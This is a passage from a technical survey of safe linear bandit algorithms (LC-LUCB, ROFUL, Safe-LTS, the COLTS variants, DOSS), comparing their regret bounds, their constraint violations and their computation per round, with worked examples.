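With τ = 0.5 and C = 0.8, a baseline of cost 0.2 allows a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. A baseline of cost 0.45 allows only 0.05/0.35 = 1/7. The weight rises as the learner narrows down the candidate's cost:

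| Pessimistic cost of the candidate | Weight with a baseline of cost 0.2 | Weight with a baseline of cost 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

If the candidate is safe and the error bar on its cost is u, then C is at most τ + 2u, so the weight is at least g/(g + 2u). This lower bound depends only on the ratio of u to g. Since u shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations, guaranteeing the same weight with a margin six times smaller takes 36 times as many observations.

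The learner also gains less information from short steps. At a weight of 1/7, the candidate contributes one seventh of its usual signal while the noise stays the same. The weight is squared in V_t, so the round gives only 1/49 as much information about the candidate as a full trial.

### LC-LUCB and its regret bound

Pacchiano and colleagues call their algorithm for single actions LC-LUCB (linear constraint linear UCB). In each round the learner does the following:

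1. It estimates θ from the rewards and μ from the costs by regularised least squares. Because it knows c₀, it estimates only the part of μ that is orthogonal to x₀. The baseline's cost therefore has no error bar, and the baseline always counts as safe.
2. It computes a pessimistic cost for every action, with the ordinary radius β_t, and discards the actions for which this exceeds τ.
3. It computes an optimistic reward ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + α β_t w_t(x) for the remaining actions, where α is a constant greater than 1.
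4. It plays the action with the largest optimistic reward.

The new element is α, which widens the confidence intervals for reward but not for cost. This is meant to make the optimistic reward of the played action at least r⋆, the true reward of x⋆, even in rounds when x⋆ fails the safety test. When x⋆ passes, this follows from the usual argument. When it fails, the proof uses a mixture of x⋆ and the baseline, with just enough weight on the baseline to pass the test.

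Let u be the error bar on the cost of x⋆. The weight γ on x⋆ is then at least g/(g + 2u), as in the mixing rule. Mixing lowers the true reward below r⋆ by

(1 − γ)(r⋆ − r₀)

On the other side, the mixture's error bar on cost is γu, and its ordinary error bar on reward is at least as large, because the learner has to estimate θ in one more direction than μ. One of the α copies of that error bar may have to make up for an estimate that is too low. The other α − 1 copies are a pure bonus, so the optimistic reward of the mixture exceeds its true reward by at least (α − 1)γu. Optimism therefore holds if

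(α − 1)γu ≥ (1 − γ)(r⋆ − r₀)

The lower bound on γ implies that (1 − γ)/γ is at most 2u/g. After dividing by γ, it is therefore enough that (α − 1)u ≥ 2u(r⋆ − r₀)/g. The u cancels. Since rewards are at most 1, the learner can use

α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

LC-LUCB needs no exploration phase because of the cancellation. The shortfall from playing a scaled-down action shrinks together with the bonus, so one constant α works in every round. Safe-LUCB has to make that shortfall small in absolute terms before it starts to optimise.

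The rest is the argument for upper confidence bounds without a constraint, with a loss of at most (α + 1)β_t w_t(x_t) per round in place of 2β_t w_t(x_t). It gives

R(T) = Õ( (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T )

For a baseline with reward 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the factor in front of d√T is about 2.7 if the baseline costs 0.2, and 11 if it costs 0.45. The 2020 version of the analysis had 1/(τ − c₀) as its factor, without the 1 − r₀. The difference is large when the baseline is already good. With r₀ = 0.9 and g = 0.05, the old analysis widens the error bars by a factor of 41 and the new one by 5, because the new one accounts for how little reward is lost by mixing in a baseline that earns almost as much as x⋆.

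In the example of the stuck learner, α is 1 + 2 · 0.5/0.05 = 21. This raises the upper bound on the short step towards the candidate from 0.57 to about 1.4, so the learner takes the step and starts to learn about the candidate. An α of 4 would already have raised the bound to 0.7, the candidate's true reward, but the formula gives a much larger value because it has to cover the worst case.

With several constraints the same proof works, and g becomes the baseline's smallest margin to any threshold. If the learner knows that x₀ is safe but not its reward or cost, it can play x₀ repeatedly at the start until it has good enough estimates. The regret from this is of order

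log(T/δ) · max{ (1 − r₀)/g², 1/(1 − r₀) }

which for r₀ = 0.5 and g = 0.05 is 200 times the logarithm. It is almost a one-off cost, since it grows only logarithmically with T, but for a small margin it can exceed the main term for a long time. Some such dependence on 1/g is unavoidable, according to a lower bound in the same paper.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested LC-LUCB in simulations with 10-dimensional actions and the zero vector as baseline, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The problem was harder at lower thresholds, as the bound predicts. At every threshold LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS, a Thompson sampling algorithm for the same problem.

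The √T bound does not settle the question Amani and colleagues left open, because their learner does not see costs. In their model, playing x gives information about ⟨x, θ⟩, but its cost is ⟨Bx, θ⟩. If B swaps the first two coordinates, for example, the cost of an action along the first coordinate depends only on the second coordinate of θ, so the learner can play this action forever without narrowing the error bar on its cost. The error bars on reward and cost then no longer shrink together, and u does not cancel. Pacchiano and colleagues claim the better rate for that model only in special cases, such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity.

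### Star-convex action sets

The proof for LC-LUCB requires that the learner can play the mixture of x⋆ and the baseline. Pacchiano and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the action set is star-convex around x₀, which means that it contains the line segment from x₀ to each of its points. Every convex set that contains x₀ has this property, and so does any union of line segments that all start at x₀.

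Without star-convexity, the learner may have no safe first step, as with the unrelated arms of a multi-armed bandit. Gaps between the baseline and a candidate action can also leave the learner stuck. Suppose the only actions are the baseline, the candidate and their midpoint, the candidate's pessimistic cost is 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. If the baseline costs 0.2, the midpoint has a pessimistic cost of exactly 0.5, so the learner can start there. If the baseline costs 0.45, the midpoint's pessimistic cost is 0.625, and the learner can never leave the baseline. Star-convexity is therefore sufficient but not always necessary, and how large a gap the learner can cross depends on the baseline margin.

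The condition also relies on linear costs. If costs are nonlinear, a point halfway to the candidate can be more dangerous than the candidate.

Finding the action with the largest upper bound is computationally hard in general, even when the action set is star-convex. It is easy when the action set consists of finitely many segments from x₀. The learner uses a line search on each segment to find the furthest point from x₀ that passes the safety test. The optimistic reward is a convex function of x, so its maximum over the safe part of a segment is at either x₀ or this furthest point. The learner therefore only has to compare x₀ with the furthest safe point on each segment.

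### OPLB and OPB: mixing by lottery

If only the policy's expected cost has to meet the threshold, the learner can choose randomly between the baseline action and the candidate, with probabilities that satisfy this constraint. It then needs no action that lies between the two. OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), the algorithm from the 2020 paper, works this way and therefore needs no condition on the shape of the action set.

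The proof follows the one for LC-LUCB, with a policy's average action in place of a single action. Averaging is linear, so the mixing rule and the value of α carry over. The analysis has one new term because the learner observes the action it drew, not the average. The difference has mean zero in each round, and a martingale bound limits its total to order α√(dT), up to logarithms, which is no larger than the main term. The regret bound is again Õ((1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T), but regret is now measured against the best safe policy.

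With a baseline of cost 0.45 and a candidate that might cost 0.8, OPLB may give the candidate to one patient in seven. Those patients may receive a treatment over the limit, while LC-LUCB gives every patient an intermediate treatment within it. But OPLB learns faster at this stage, because it makes a full-strength observation of the candidate in one round out of seven, while LC-LUCB gets the equivalent of 1/49 of such an observation in each round.

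OPLB's optimisation problem can be intractable even on the finite bundles of segments that LC-LUCB handles easily. For multi-armed bandits there is a much simpler version, OPB. It computes an upper bound on the reward of each arm, again widened by α, and an upper bound on its cost. It then solves

maximise Σ_a π(a) · (upper bound on reward of a)

subject to Σ_a π(a) · (upper bound on cost of a) ≤ τ

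over all probability distributions π. This is a linear program with one constraint besides the requirement that π be a distribution, so some optimal solution uses at most two arms. The learner can find it by checking pairs of arms, without a solver. With m constraints it needs at most m + 1 arms.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that OPB has regret Õ((1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · √(AT)). Treating the arms as a linear bandit with d = A and running OPLB would give A√T in place of √(AT). With 100 arms, OPB's bound is 10 times smaller.

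### Safe sets with sharp corners

The analyses so far assume that the safe set has a flat boundary, given by one or a few linear constraints. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, study boundaries of arbitrary shape. In their model, each action produces a noisy vector of responses whose mean is an unknown linear function of the action. This mean must stay inside a known set, and the reward can be any known function of it that does not change too abruptly.

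A learner that is unsure of the response has to keep a small ball around its estimate inside the set. The narrower a corner of the set is, the further the estimate has to stay from the tip. To measure this, we shrink the set by h, keeping only the points whose surrounding ball of radius h lies in the set. The sharpness of the set at h is the greatest distance from any point of the original set to the shrunken one.

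The sharpness of a disc is h. The sharpness of a polygon whose narrowest corner has angle φ is at least h/sin(φ/2), which is 1.4h for a right angle and 11.5h for an angle of 10 degrees. The paper proves that sharpness grows at most linearly in h for every bounded, closed convex set with an interior. The same is true of some non-convex sets, provided that every point of the set belongs to a solid polytope inside it.

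A cusp breaks this condition. In the region between the curves y = x² and y = −x², a ball of radius h fits only at a distance of about √h from the tip, where the curves touch. For h = 0.0001, that distance is 0.01, a hundred times h.

The algorithm in the paper resembles Safe-LUCB: T′ rounds of random safe actions, then optimism inside an inner estimate. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

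T′ + T · sharpness(1/√T′) + √T

If sharpness is linear, the best choice of T′ gives T^{2/3} again. For the cusp, the same formula gives T^{4/5}, or about 63,000 for a million rounds. To choose T′, the learner also needs a lower bound on the radius of the largest ball that fits into the set of feasible responses. Hutchinson and colleagues ran simulations with three polytopes that had the same largest ball but different corners, and found that the sharpness of the corners affected the regret, though they ran only six trials for each polytope.

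### Optimism about directions

LC-LUCB widens the reward error bars by a factor that the learner fixes in advance from worst-case quantities and can't reduce as data come in. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids this widening. It places the baseline at the origin, with zero reward and zero cost, so that g = τ. Scaling up an action with positive reward then increases its reward, so the best safe action lies as far out in its direction as the constraint and the action set allow, and the learner's main task is to choose that direction.

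The ROFUL algorithm uses two estimates of the safe set. Given the error bars on cost, the optimistic set contains every action whose cost could be at most τ, and the pessimistic set contains every action whose cost is certain to be at most τ. ROFUL picks the action x̃_t in the optimistic set with the largest ordinary upper bound on reward, scales it down until it lies in the pessimistic set, and plays the result. With high probability x⋆ is in the optimistic set, so the upper bound for x̃_t is at least r⋆ without any widening.

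Under this rule, the stuck learner would pick the candidate immediately. The candidate is in the optimistic set because its cost could be as low as 0.2, and its reward upper bound of 1.0 exceeds b's reward of 0.6. The learner would then take the permitted step of one seventh in that direction.

The loss from scaling down is at most a constant times β_t w_t(x_t)/τ, so the elliptical potential lemma applies and the regret is Õ(d√T/τ). Fixed widening gives the same order, and which constant is smaller depends on the problem. Suppose the learner knows only that θ and μ have length at most 1, and τ = 0.5. The leading constant is then 6 for fixed widening and 4(1 + ‖θ‖) for ROFUL, where ‖θ‖ is the true length of θ. ROFUL's constant is 4.8 if ‖θ‖ = 0.2 and 8 if ‖θ‖ = 1.

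Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with fixed widening in simulations with 30 random problems each. ROFUL had lower average regret when they drew τ between 0.25 and 1. When they drew τ between 0.05 and 0.25, the two methods had similar average regret, but the results for fixed widening varied less.

The same idea gives √T regret for curved constraints, where the vector of mean costs must stay inside a known convex set that contains a ball of radius r around the origin. If any point of the set is scaled towards the origin by a factor α, the ball of radius (1 − α)r around the scaled point lies inside the set. The learner can therefore make room for its error bars by moving inwards, and r plays the role of the margin. The rate is better than the T^{2/3} in the paper on sharpness because the reward is linear here and the learner needs small error bars only for the actions it plays.

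Better bounds are possible when one direction clearly beats the others. Let Δ be the gap between r⋆ and the best reward that any safe action in another direction can reach. For a finite bundle of segments the gap is usually positive. For a ball it is zero, because there are directions arbitrarily close to the best one. If Δ is positive, ROFUL picks a wrong direction at most about d²/(τ²Δ²) times, up to logarithms. A learner that knows Δ can therefore wait until it has played one direction more often than that, commit to it, and only learn how far it may go. Its regret is

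Õ( d²/(τ²Δ) + √T/τ )

The term that grows with T no longer depends on the dimension. In an unconstrained multi-armed bandit, a positive gap removes √T from the bound. Here √T remains because the learner still has to locate the edge of the safe set along the right direction. After t rounds it knows the edge only to within about 1/√t, so it has to stop short by that much.

For finite bundles of segments, Hutchinson and colleagues also propose Safe-PE, which works in phases that double in length. In each phase the learner plays the safe actions it is least certain about, drops directions with low estimated reward, and extends the others as far as it can prove safe. An error bar for one direction covers every point on its segment, so the learner needs only k error bars, one per direction. These contribute a factor of about √(log k), compared with √d for the full ellipsoid. If the noise is independent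 across rounds and k is much smaller than 2^d, the regret is Õ(√(dT)/τ²).

This bound is smaller than ROFUL's by a factor of √d but larger by a factor of 1/τ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with τ = 0.1 it improves on ROFUL's only when d is above 100. Performance in practice may differ from what the bounds suggest. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, ROFUL had clearly lower regret than Safe-PE.

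## Thompson sampling with unknown constraints

Thompson sampling avoids the hard search for the largest upper confidence bound that LC-LUCB and ROFUL need. But its regret proof requires a fixed share of the random draws to be optimistic, meaning that the played action's sampled value is at least r⋆, the true reward of x⋆. A safety constraint can make such draws very rare.

### When the best action is missing

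Without a constraint, a draw is optimistic whenever the sampled value of x⋆ is at least r⋆. Under hard enforcement, the estimated safe set may not contain x⋆, so even after such a draw the learner may have to choose an action with a low sampled value.

The effect can be large, as the stuck learner shows. It is allowed to go only one seventh of the way from its baseline, with reward 0.5, to the candidate, with reward 0.7. Suppose it samples the candidate's reward with standard normal noise scaled to the error bar of 0.3. If it could play the candidate, half of its draws would be optimistic, meaning at least 0.7. For the step it is allowed to take, a draw of z error bars gives a sampled value of about 0.53 + 0.043z, which reaches 0.7 only if z is at least 4. This happens about once in 30,000 rounds.

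The learner does not stay stuck that long, because the short step already beats the familiar action b, which has a reward of 0.6, when z exceeds 1.67. This happens in about 5% of rounds. Random noise therefore helps the learner escape, but the usual proof fails because almost no draws are optimistic.

### Safe-LTS

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, solved this by enlarging the noise. Their action set is convex and contains the zero vector, which has zero cost. Because the threshold C is positive, the zero vector is a baseline with margin C. In each round, their algorithm Safe-LTS draws a reward vector θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t, as ordinary Thompson sampling does, and plays the action with the largest sampled reward ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩ among those that pass LC-LUCB's pessimistic cost test. Only the reward vector is sampled, so an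 unlucky draw cannot make the learner play an unsafe action.

The noise must be large enough that, in any given direction, it reaches at least

1 + 2LS/C

with some fixed probability p. Here L is an upper bound on the length of every action, and S is an upper bound on the lengths of θ and μ. Without a constraint, the noise only has to reach 1.

The extra term comes from comparing the played action with a scaled-down copy of x⋆. Write e for β_t w_t(x⋆), the error bar on x⋆. The pessimistic cost of x⋆ is at most C + 2e, so multiplying x⋆ by α = 1/(1 + 2e/C) makes it pass the test. The played action therefore has a sampled value of at least α⟨x⋆, θ̃_t⟩, and the draw is optimistic if

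⟨x⋆, θ̃_t⟩ ≥ (1 + 2e/C) · r⋆

The estimated reward of x⋆ may be too low by e, so the noise has to add at least e + 2e·r⋆/C. It adds e times the component of η_t in one particular direction, so this component must be at least 1 + 2r⋆/C. Since the learner does not know r⋆, it uses the upper bound LS instead.

The proof for LC-LUCB relies on the same cancellation. When L = S = 1 and the baseline has zero reward and zero cost, LC-LUCB widens its reward intervals by the same factor as Safe-LTS, 1 + 2/τ, where τ is the threshold that Moradipari and colleagues call C. Like LC-LUCB, Safe-LTS therefore needs no separate exploration phase.

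Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

(1 + 2LS/C) · d^{3/2} √T

The threshold C affects the regret bound only through the noise. Moradipari and colleagues emphasise that the regret has the same order as without constraints, which is true of its growth in d and T if C is treated as a constant. With L = S = 1, the extra factor is 5 when C = 0.5 and 41 when C = 0.05.

Intuitively, the learner needs the larger noise only at the start, while its estimated safe set is small. Moradipari and colleagues tried noise that shrinks linearly to zero over the run. This lowered regret in their simulations, but they have no regret bound for it.

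The simulations lasted 10,000 rounds, mostly on random problems with four-dimensional actions. Over 20 problems, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as ordinary Thompson sampling given the true safe set. Over 30 problems, it had lower average regret than Safe-LUCB and than plain upper confidence bounds restricted to the estimated safe set, and its results varied less from problem to problem.

The comparison with upper confidence bounds widened by 1 + 2LS/C is less clear. On one two-dimensional problem with C = 0.0615, the widened method had almost linear regret, but on randomly generated problems it usually did better than Safe-LTS. Moradipari and colleagues took the two-dimensional result as evidence that widening does not guarantee √T regret, but the later bound for LC-LUCB, which widens in the same way, suggests that it does. With L = S = 1 and C = 0.0615, the widening factor is about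 34, so 34d√T is 6,800 for two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, before constants and logarithms. Regret can therefore look linear for the entire run and still satisfy the bound.

### One noise vector for the reward and all the costs

Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (COLTS), the method of Gangrade and Saligrama, randomises the constraints as well as the reward. There may be m of them, of the form ⟨x, μ_i⟩ ≤ τ_i. In each round the learner draws a single random vector ζ_t and sets

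θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t

μ̃_{i,t} = μ̂_{i,t} − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t for every constraint i

The learner then looks for the action with the largest sampled reward among those whose sampled costs meet the thresholds. The cost constraints are linear, so if the action set is a polytope, the learner can solve this problem by linear programming.

Adding the noise to the reward and subtracting it from the costs makes the same actions look both better and safer. If the component of ζ_t that affects x⋆ is at least 1, the noise raises the estimated reward of x⋆ and lowers each of its m estimated costs by at least the error bar. Then x⋆ satisfies the sampled constraints and has a sampled value of at least r⋆. This event, which Gangrade and Saligrama call local optimism, depends on a single random number regardless of how many constraints there are.

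The required size is 1, as in the unconstrained problem, because the proof can now use x⋆ itself instead of a scaled-down copy. The noise therefore need not grow when the threshold is small. Gangrade and Saligrama draw ζ_t uniformly from a sphere of radius √(3d) and find by simulation that local optimism then has a probability of at least 0.28 in every dimension.

A more obvious design would draw separate noise for the reward and for each constraint. Suppose the estimates are exactly right and x⋆ lies on the boundary of ten constraints. With separate draws, x⋆ satisfies each perturbed constraint with probability 1/2, so it satisfies all ten with probability 1/1,024. With a shared noise vector, it satisfies all of them with probability 1/2, however many there are.

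Gangrade and Saligrama compared shared and independent noise on a two-dimensional problem whose feasible set is a regular polygon with the optimum at one corner. As they increased the number of sides from 10 to 1,000, the frequency of local optimism hardly changed with shared noise but fell exponentially with independent noise.

However, a draw can be useful without local optimism. It is enough that some action, not necessarily x⋆, is feasible in the sampled problem and has a sampled value of at least r⋆. This happened less often with independent noise than with shared noise, but the frequency stayed stable as the number of sides grew. Gangrade and Saligrama know of no way to prove that it happens often except through local optimism. The polygon therefore shows that their proof fails for independent noise, but not that the algorithm does. In a longer simulation with nine constraints, independent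 noise led to about three times the regret of shared noise but about a third less violation.

### Looking back to the last informative round

Local optimism occurs in only some rounds, so the proof must also bound the regret in the others. Let M_t(x) be the largest possible error in the reward or cost that the sampled vectors give for action x in round t, which is about √(3d) times the ordinary error bar β_t w_t(x). Let b_t be the solution of the sampled problem, and call the round informative if the loss of b_t, r⋆ − ⟨b_t, θ⟩, is at most M_t(b_t), so that b_t can be a poor choice only to the extent that the learner was uncertain about it.

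Every round with local optimism is informative, because x⋆ is available and its sampled value is at least r⋆. Any action x that loses more than M_t(x) has a sampled value below r⋆, so it cannot be the solution.

For an uninformative round t, the proof looks back to the last informative round s. If b_s satisfies the constraints sampled in round t, then b_t has at least as large a sampled value as b_s, and so

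loss of b_t ≤ loss of b_s + M_t(b_s) + M_t(b_t) ≤ M_s(b_s) + M_t(b_s) + M_t(b_t)

The right-hand side contains only error bars. M_t(b_s) is at most M_s(b_s), up to a slowly growing factor, because the learner has more data in round t than in round s.

The difficulty is that b_s may violate the constraints sampled in round t, because the learner has drawn new ones since. The proof for Safe-LTS avoids this problem: all possible draws within a round share one estimated safe set, so it can compare them with each other. For COLTS, the proof moves b_s towards a baseline with reward r₀ and margin g. The sampled costs of b_s exceed the thresholds by at most M_s(b_s) + M_t(b_s), so a weight of about (M_s(b_s) + M_t(b_s))/g on the baseline is enough to make the mixture feasible. Mixing loses at most r⋆ − r₀ times this weight, which multiplies the regret bound by

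1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/g

This comparison exists only in the proof. The learner never has to play the mixture of b_s and the baseline.

The remaining step is to count how often the proof uses each informative round. Every round is informative with probability at least 0.14, so the average wait for the next informative round is at most about seven rounds. A martingale argument shows that this reuse of the error bars multiplies their sum by only a constant. The noise widens the error bars by a factor of √d, as it does without constraints, so the regret is again Õ(d^{3/2}√T). Gangrade and Saligrama point out that the argument also works for Thompson sampling without constraints, where it gives a simpler proof of essentially the known bound.

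### S-COLTS: a known baseline and no violations

The solution b_t satisfies only the sampled constraints, so it may be unsafe. The first variant, S-COLTS, therefore moves b_t towards the baseline until it passes the deterministic pessimistic test, then plays the resulting action. ROFUL uses the same scaling step. The safety guarantee relies only on the test, so it holds for any choice of noise.

The learner must know that the baseline is strictly safe, but it need not know the baseline's cost. If the cost is unknown, the learner first plays the baseline until it can estimate the margin to within a factor of two. It then returns to the baseline whenever M_t at the baseline is still too large compared with the margin. Up to constants and logarithms, this takes d²/g² rounds, or 32,400 for nine dimensions and a margin of 0.05. If the baseline is the zero vector, its cost is known to be zero and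 the learner can skip these rounds.

With high probability, S-COLTS has no violations, and its regret is

(1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/g) · Õ(d^{3/2}√T) + ((r⋆ − r₀)/g) · Õ(d²/g)

For r⋆ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.5 and g = 0.05, the first factor is 5. The corresponding factor for LC-LUCB is 11, because it replaces r⋆ by its largest possible value of 1. LC-LUCB has to choose its widening before it knows r⋆, whereas S-COLTS never uses the factor at all, since it appears only in the analysis. (LC-LUCB's bound is still smaller by √d.)

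The action set only needs to be star-convex around the baseline. For example, if a doctor has several drugs, each available in any dose up to a maximum, the set of options is star-convex around the zero dose. If effects and side effects are linear in the dose, S-COLTS finds the best safe dose across all the drugs.

### E-COLTS: an unknown safe action

Without a known baseline, the learner can only aim for soft enforcement. E-COLTS skips the scaling step and plays b_t itself, which exceeds the thresholds by at most M_t(b_t). The missing baseline also means that the sampled constraints may have no solution and that there is no safe action to mix with in the look-back argument.

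E-COLTS handles both with forced exploration. It assumes that the action set is convex and that some action has a positive margin, though the learner need not know which. The learner cycles through a fixed set of well-separated actions often enough that, after t rounds, its error bars in every direction are at most of order t^(−1/4). An action with margin γ satisfies the sampled constraints once t is well above 1/γ⁴, and can then serve as the baseline in the proof.

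The positive violation is Õ(d^{3/2}√T). If some action has margin γ and loss Δ compared with x⋆, the regret is at most

(1 + Δ/γ) · Õ(d^{3/2}√T) + Õ(d³/γ⁴)

with a constant in the last term that depends on how well the exploration actions are separated. (A summary table in the paper has d in place of d³, but the proof gives d³.) The bound holds for every action with a positive margin, so the most favourable one counts. For example, an action with margin 0.5 and loss 0.4 gives a first factor of 1.8 and a 1/γ⁴ of 16. Another action, with margin 0.1 and loss 0.02, gives a first factor of only 1.2, but its 1/γ⁴ is 10,000. The second action gives the better bound in a long enough run, and the learner benefits from it without having to identify it.

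Gangrade and Saligrama expect that in practice the learner needs forced exploration only in rounds where the sampled problem has no solution. This would follow if the algorithm's own choices shrank every error bar at the rate t^(−1/4), but nobody has proved that they do.

### R-COLTS: drawing again

R-COLTS assumes only that a feasible action exists. In each round, the learner makes several independent draws of ζ_t, solves the sampled problem for each draw whose constraints can be satisfied, and plays the solution with the largest sampled value.

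Each draw is locally optimistic with probability at least 0.28, so the probability that none of n draws is locally optimistic is at most 0.72ⁿ, which is about 0.0014 for 20 draws. To bound this probability over all rounds together, the learner makes about 4 log(t²/δ) draws in round t. For δ = 0.1, this is about 65 draws in round 1,000 and 97 in round 50,000.

With high probability, the played action then has a sampled value of at least r⋆ in every round. Its loss is at most M_t(x_t), and so is its excess cost, up to a logarithmic adjustment for the extra draws. Summing over rounds gives

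regret and positive violation both Õ(d^{3/2}√T)

The bound does not depend on a margin because the proof does not require comparing solutions from different rounds. The bound holds even if no action is strictly safe, in which case the bound for E-COLTS is infinite.

For multi-armed bandits, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama argued in 2022 that Thompson sampling with one draw per round cannot achieve sublinear regret when each arm has to be safe. Single-draw methods can do well under other constraints. In *Thompson Sampling for Linearly Constrained Bandits* (2020), the constraint is a linear condition on the probability of earning a reward in each round, and both regret and cumulative violation are of order log T. *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) treats knapsack and conservative constraints. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via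 Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to find out whether a feasible action exists.

R-COLTS also extends most easily to contextual problems. Its bound holds for any sequence of contexts, because local optimism applies to the best safe action of each round separately. S-COLTS needs a single action that is safe in every context, with a known lower bound on its margin. Assuming a safe policy, such as a known safe dose for each body weight, would be more realistic. But the learner would then have to know the margin of that dose for patients unlike any it has treated, and Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open.

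### Computation per round

The optimistic methods reach regret of order d√T only if they solve their NP-hard search exactly. The usual shortcut replaces the ellipsoid around θ̂_t with a larger polytope that has 2d corners. The most favourable θ is then a corner, so the learner can solve one problem per corner and take the best answer. The polytope is wider than the ellipsoid by a factor of up to √d, which raises the regret bound to d^{3/2}√T. Thompson sampling that runs in reasonable time therefore has a regret bound no worse in its dependence on d than that of optimistic methods using this shortcut.

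Computation time depends on the type of optimization problem as well as the number solved. The pessimistic test is a second-order cone constraint because it contains the width w_t(x), the length of x after a linear transformation. Gangrade and Saligrama say that solvers commonly take up to ten times as long with such constraints as with linear ones. The problem also becomes harder numerically over time, because a learner with low regret collects most of its data in one direction, which makes w_t very uneven across directions. S-COLTS uses the pessimistic test only along the segment from b_t to the baseline, where a one-dimensional search is enough.

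The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on margins.

| Method | What it requires | Regret | Positive violation | Problems to solve in round t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimism | known baseline | d√T | 0 | NP-hard |
| Relaxed optimism | known baseline | d^{3/2}√T | 0 | 2d, with conic constraints |
| Safe-LTS | known baseline | d^{3/2}√T | 0 | 1, with conic constraints |
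| S-COLTS | known baseline | d^{3/2}√T | 0 | 1, with linear constraints |
| E-COLTS | some strictly safe action | d^{3/2}√T | d^{3/2}√T | at most 1, with linear constraints |
| R-COLTS | some feasible action | d^{3/2}√T | d^{3/2}√T | about log t, with linear constraints |

The difference in computation is largest under soft enforcement. DOSS, an algorithm that is optimistic about both reward and cost, has regret and violation of order d√T, but the same polytope relaxation requires solving (2d)^(m+1) problems per round. With nine dimensions and nine constraints, DOSS must solve 3.6 trillion problems per round, while R-COLTS solves roughly a hundred.

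### Simulations of COLTS

Gangrade and Saligrama tested the methods on one main problem, with nine dimensions and nine constraints. The constraint vectors came from a published 9 × 9 matrix, and every threshold was 0.27. The zero vector was always safe. Each method ran 100 times for 50,000 rounds.

With the zero vector as the known baseline, neither S-COLTS nor Safe-LTS violated a constraint in any run. S-COLTS had slightly lower median regret and was about 5.2 times faster per round, taking 18.7 minutes on a laptop for all its runs, compared with 96.7 minutes for Safe-LTS. Gangrade and Saligrama did not run the relaxed optimistic methods, which they expected to be about 18 times slower than Safe-LTS.

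For soft enforcement, they ran R-COLTS with one, two and three draws per round. With one draw, R-COLTS is the same as E-COLTS without forced exploration. Its median final regret was about 600, far below the 6,600 they calculated as the scale of d√T with a logarithmic factor. The positive violation was about half of that scale, or roughly 0.07 per round. This is a quarter of the threshold, so the learner was still far from safe on average. A second draw per round lowered the regret considerably and raised the violation slightly, and a third made less difference.

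Gangrade and Saligrama conclude that their methods match or outperform the state of the art in simulations. For hard enforcement, they compared against one competitor on one problem, and for soft enforcement they tested no competitor. They also used noise of length 0.5, chosen after trying 41 noise levels on the same problem, although their theorems require 5.2. The safety guarantee of S-COLTS still covers this choice, but the regret bounds do not. The simulations also never tested the case for which E-COLTS needs its forced exploration, a sampled problem with no solution, because the zero vector satisfied every sampled constraint.

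## Linear bandits that tolerate small violations

Under soft enforcement, a learner can consider any action not yet shown to be unsafe, instead of only those already shown to be safe. It allows an action if at least one cost vector in the confidence ellipsoid gives that action a cost of at most τ, then plays the allowed action with the largest upper confidence bound on reward. This rule is known as double optimism because it uses the most favourable value consistent with the data for both reward and cost.

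The stuck learner would now choose the candidate immediately, as it does under ROFUL, but would play it without scaling it down towards a baseline.

Double optimism needs no baseline because the learner never has to be certain that an action is safe. The factor 1/g also disappears. In the pessimistic proofs, it accounts for the rounds in which x⋆ fails the safety test. Under double optimism, x⋆ passes in every round as long as the true cost vector μ lies in the ellipsoid, so the ordinary upper confidence bound is enough.

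### How one violation limits later ones

Suppose the learner plays x_t. Some plausible cost vector puts its cost at or below τ, and the true vector μ lies in the same ellipsoid. The two costs can therefore differ by at most

u_t = 2β_t w_t(x_t)

so x_t exceeds the threshold by at most u_t. By the usual argument for upper confidence bounds, its loss in reward is also at most u_t.

A violation of 0.2 is therefore possible only if u_t is at least 0.2, which means that the learner still knows little about the action. Playing it adds data in the action's direction. By the elliptical potential lemma, the sum of all the u_t² is at most Q, which is of order d² log² T. Each violation larger than ε adds at least ε² to this sum, so there can be at most Q/ε² of them.

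By Cauchy–Schwarz, the u_t sum to at most √(TQ), so regret and positive violation are both Õ(d√T). *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) proves this for DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection). *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) presents an early version called DOSLB. The DOSS bound holds for several constraints at once and covers positive violation, whereas some other methods control only signed violation.

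### Logarithmic bounds for finitely many arms

Soft enforcement also works for unrelated arms, where hard enforcement can be impossible. The learner pulls every arm once and then applies double optimism. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) analyses this method and compares the learner with the best single safe arm, not the best safe mixture of arms.

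Let Δ_i be the amount by which arm i's reward falls below that of the best safe arm, and Γ_i the amount by which its cost exceeds τ, with negative values set to zero. After N pulls, the error bars are about √(log T/N). An unsafe arm therefore fails the cost test after about log T/Γ_i² pulls, and an arm with low reward stops looking best after about log T/Δ_i² pulls. An arm with both faults is eliminated after about log T/max(Δ_i, Γ_i)² pulls.

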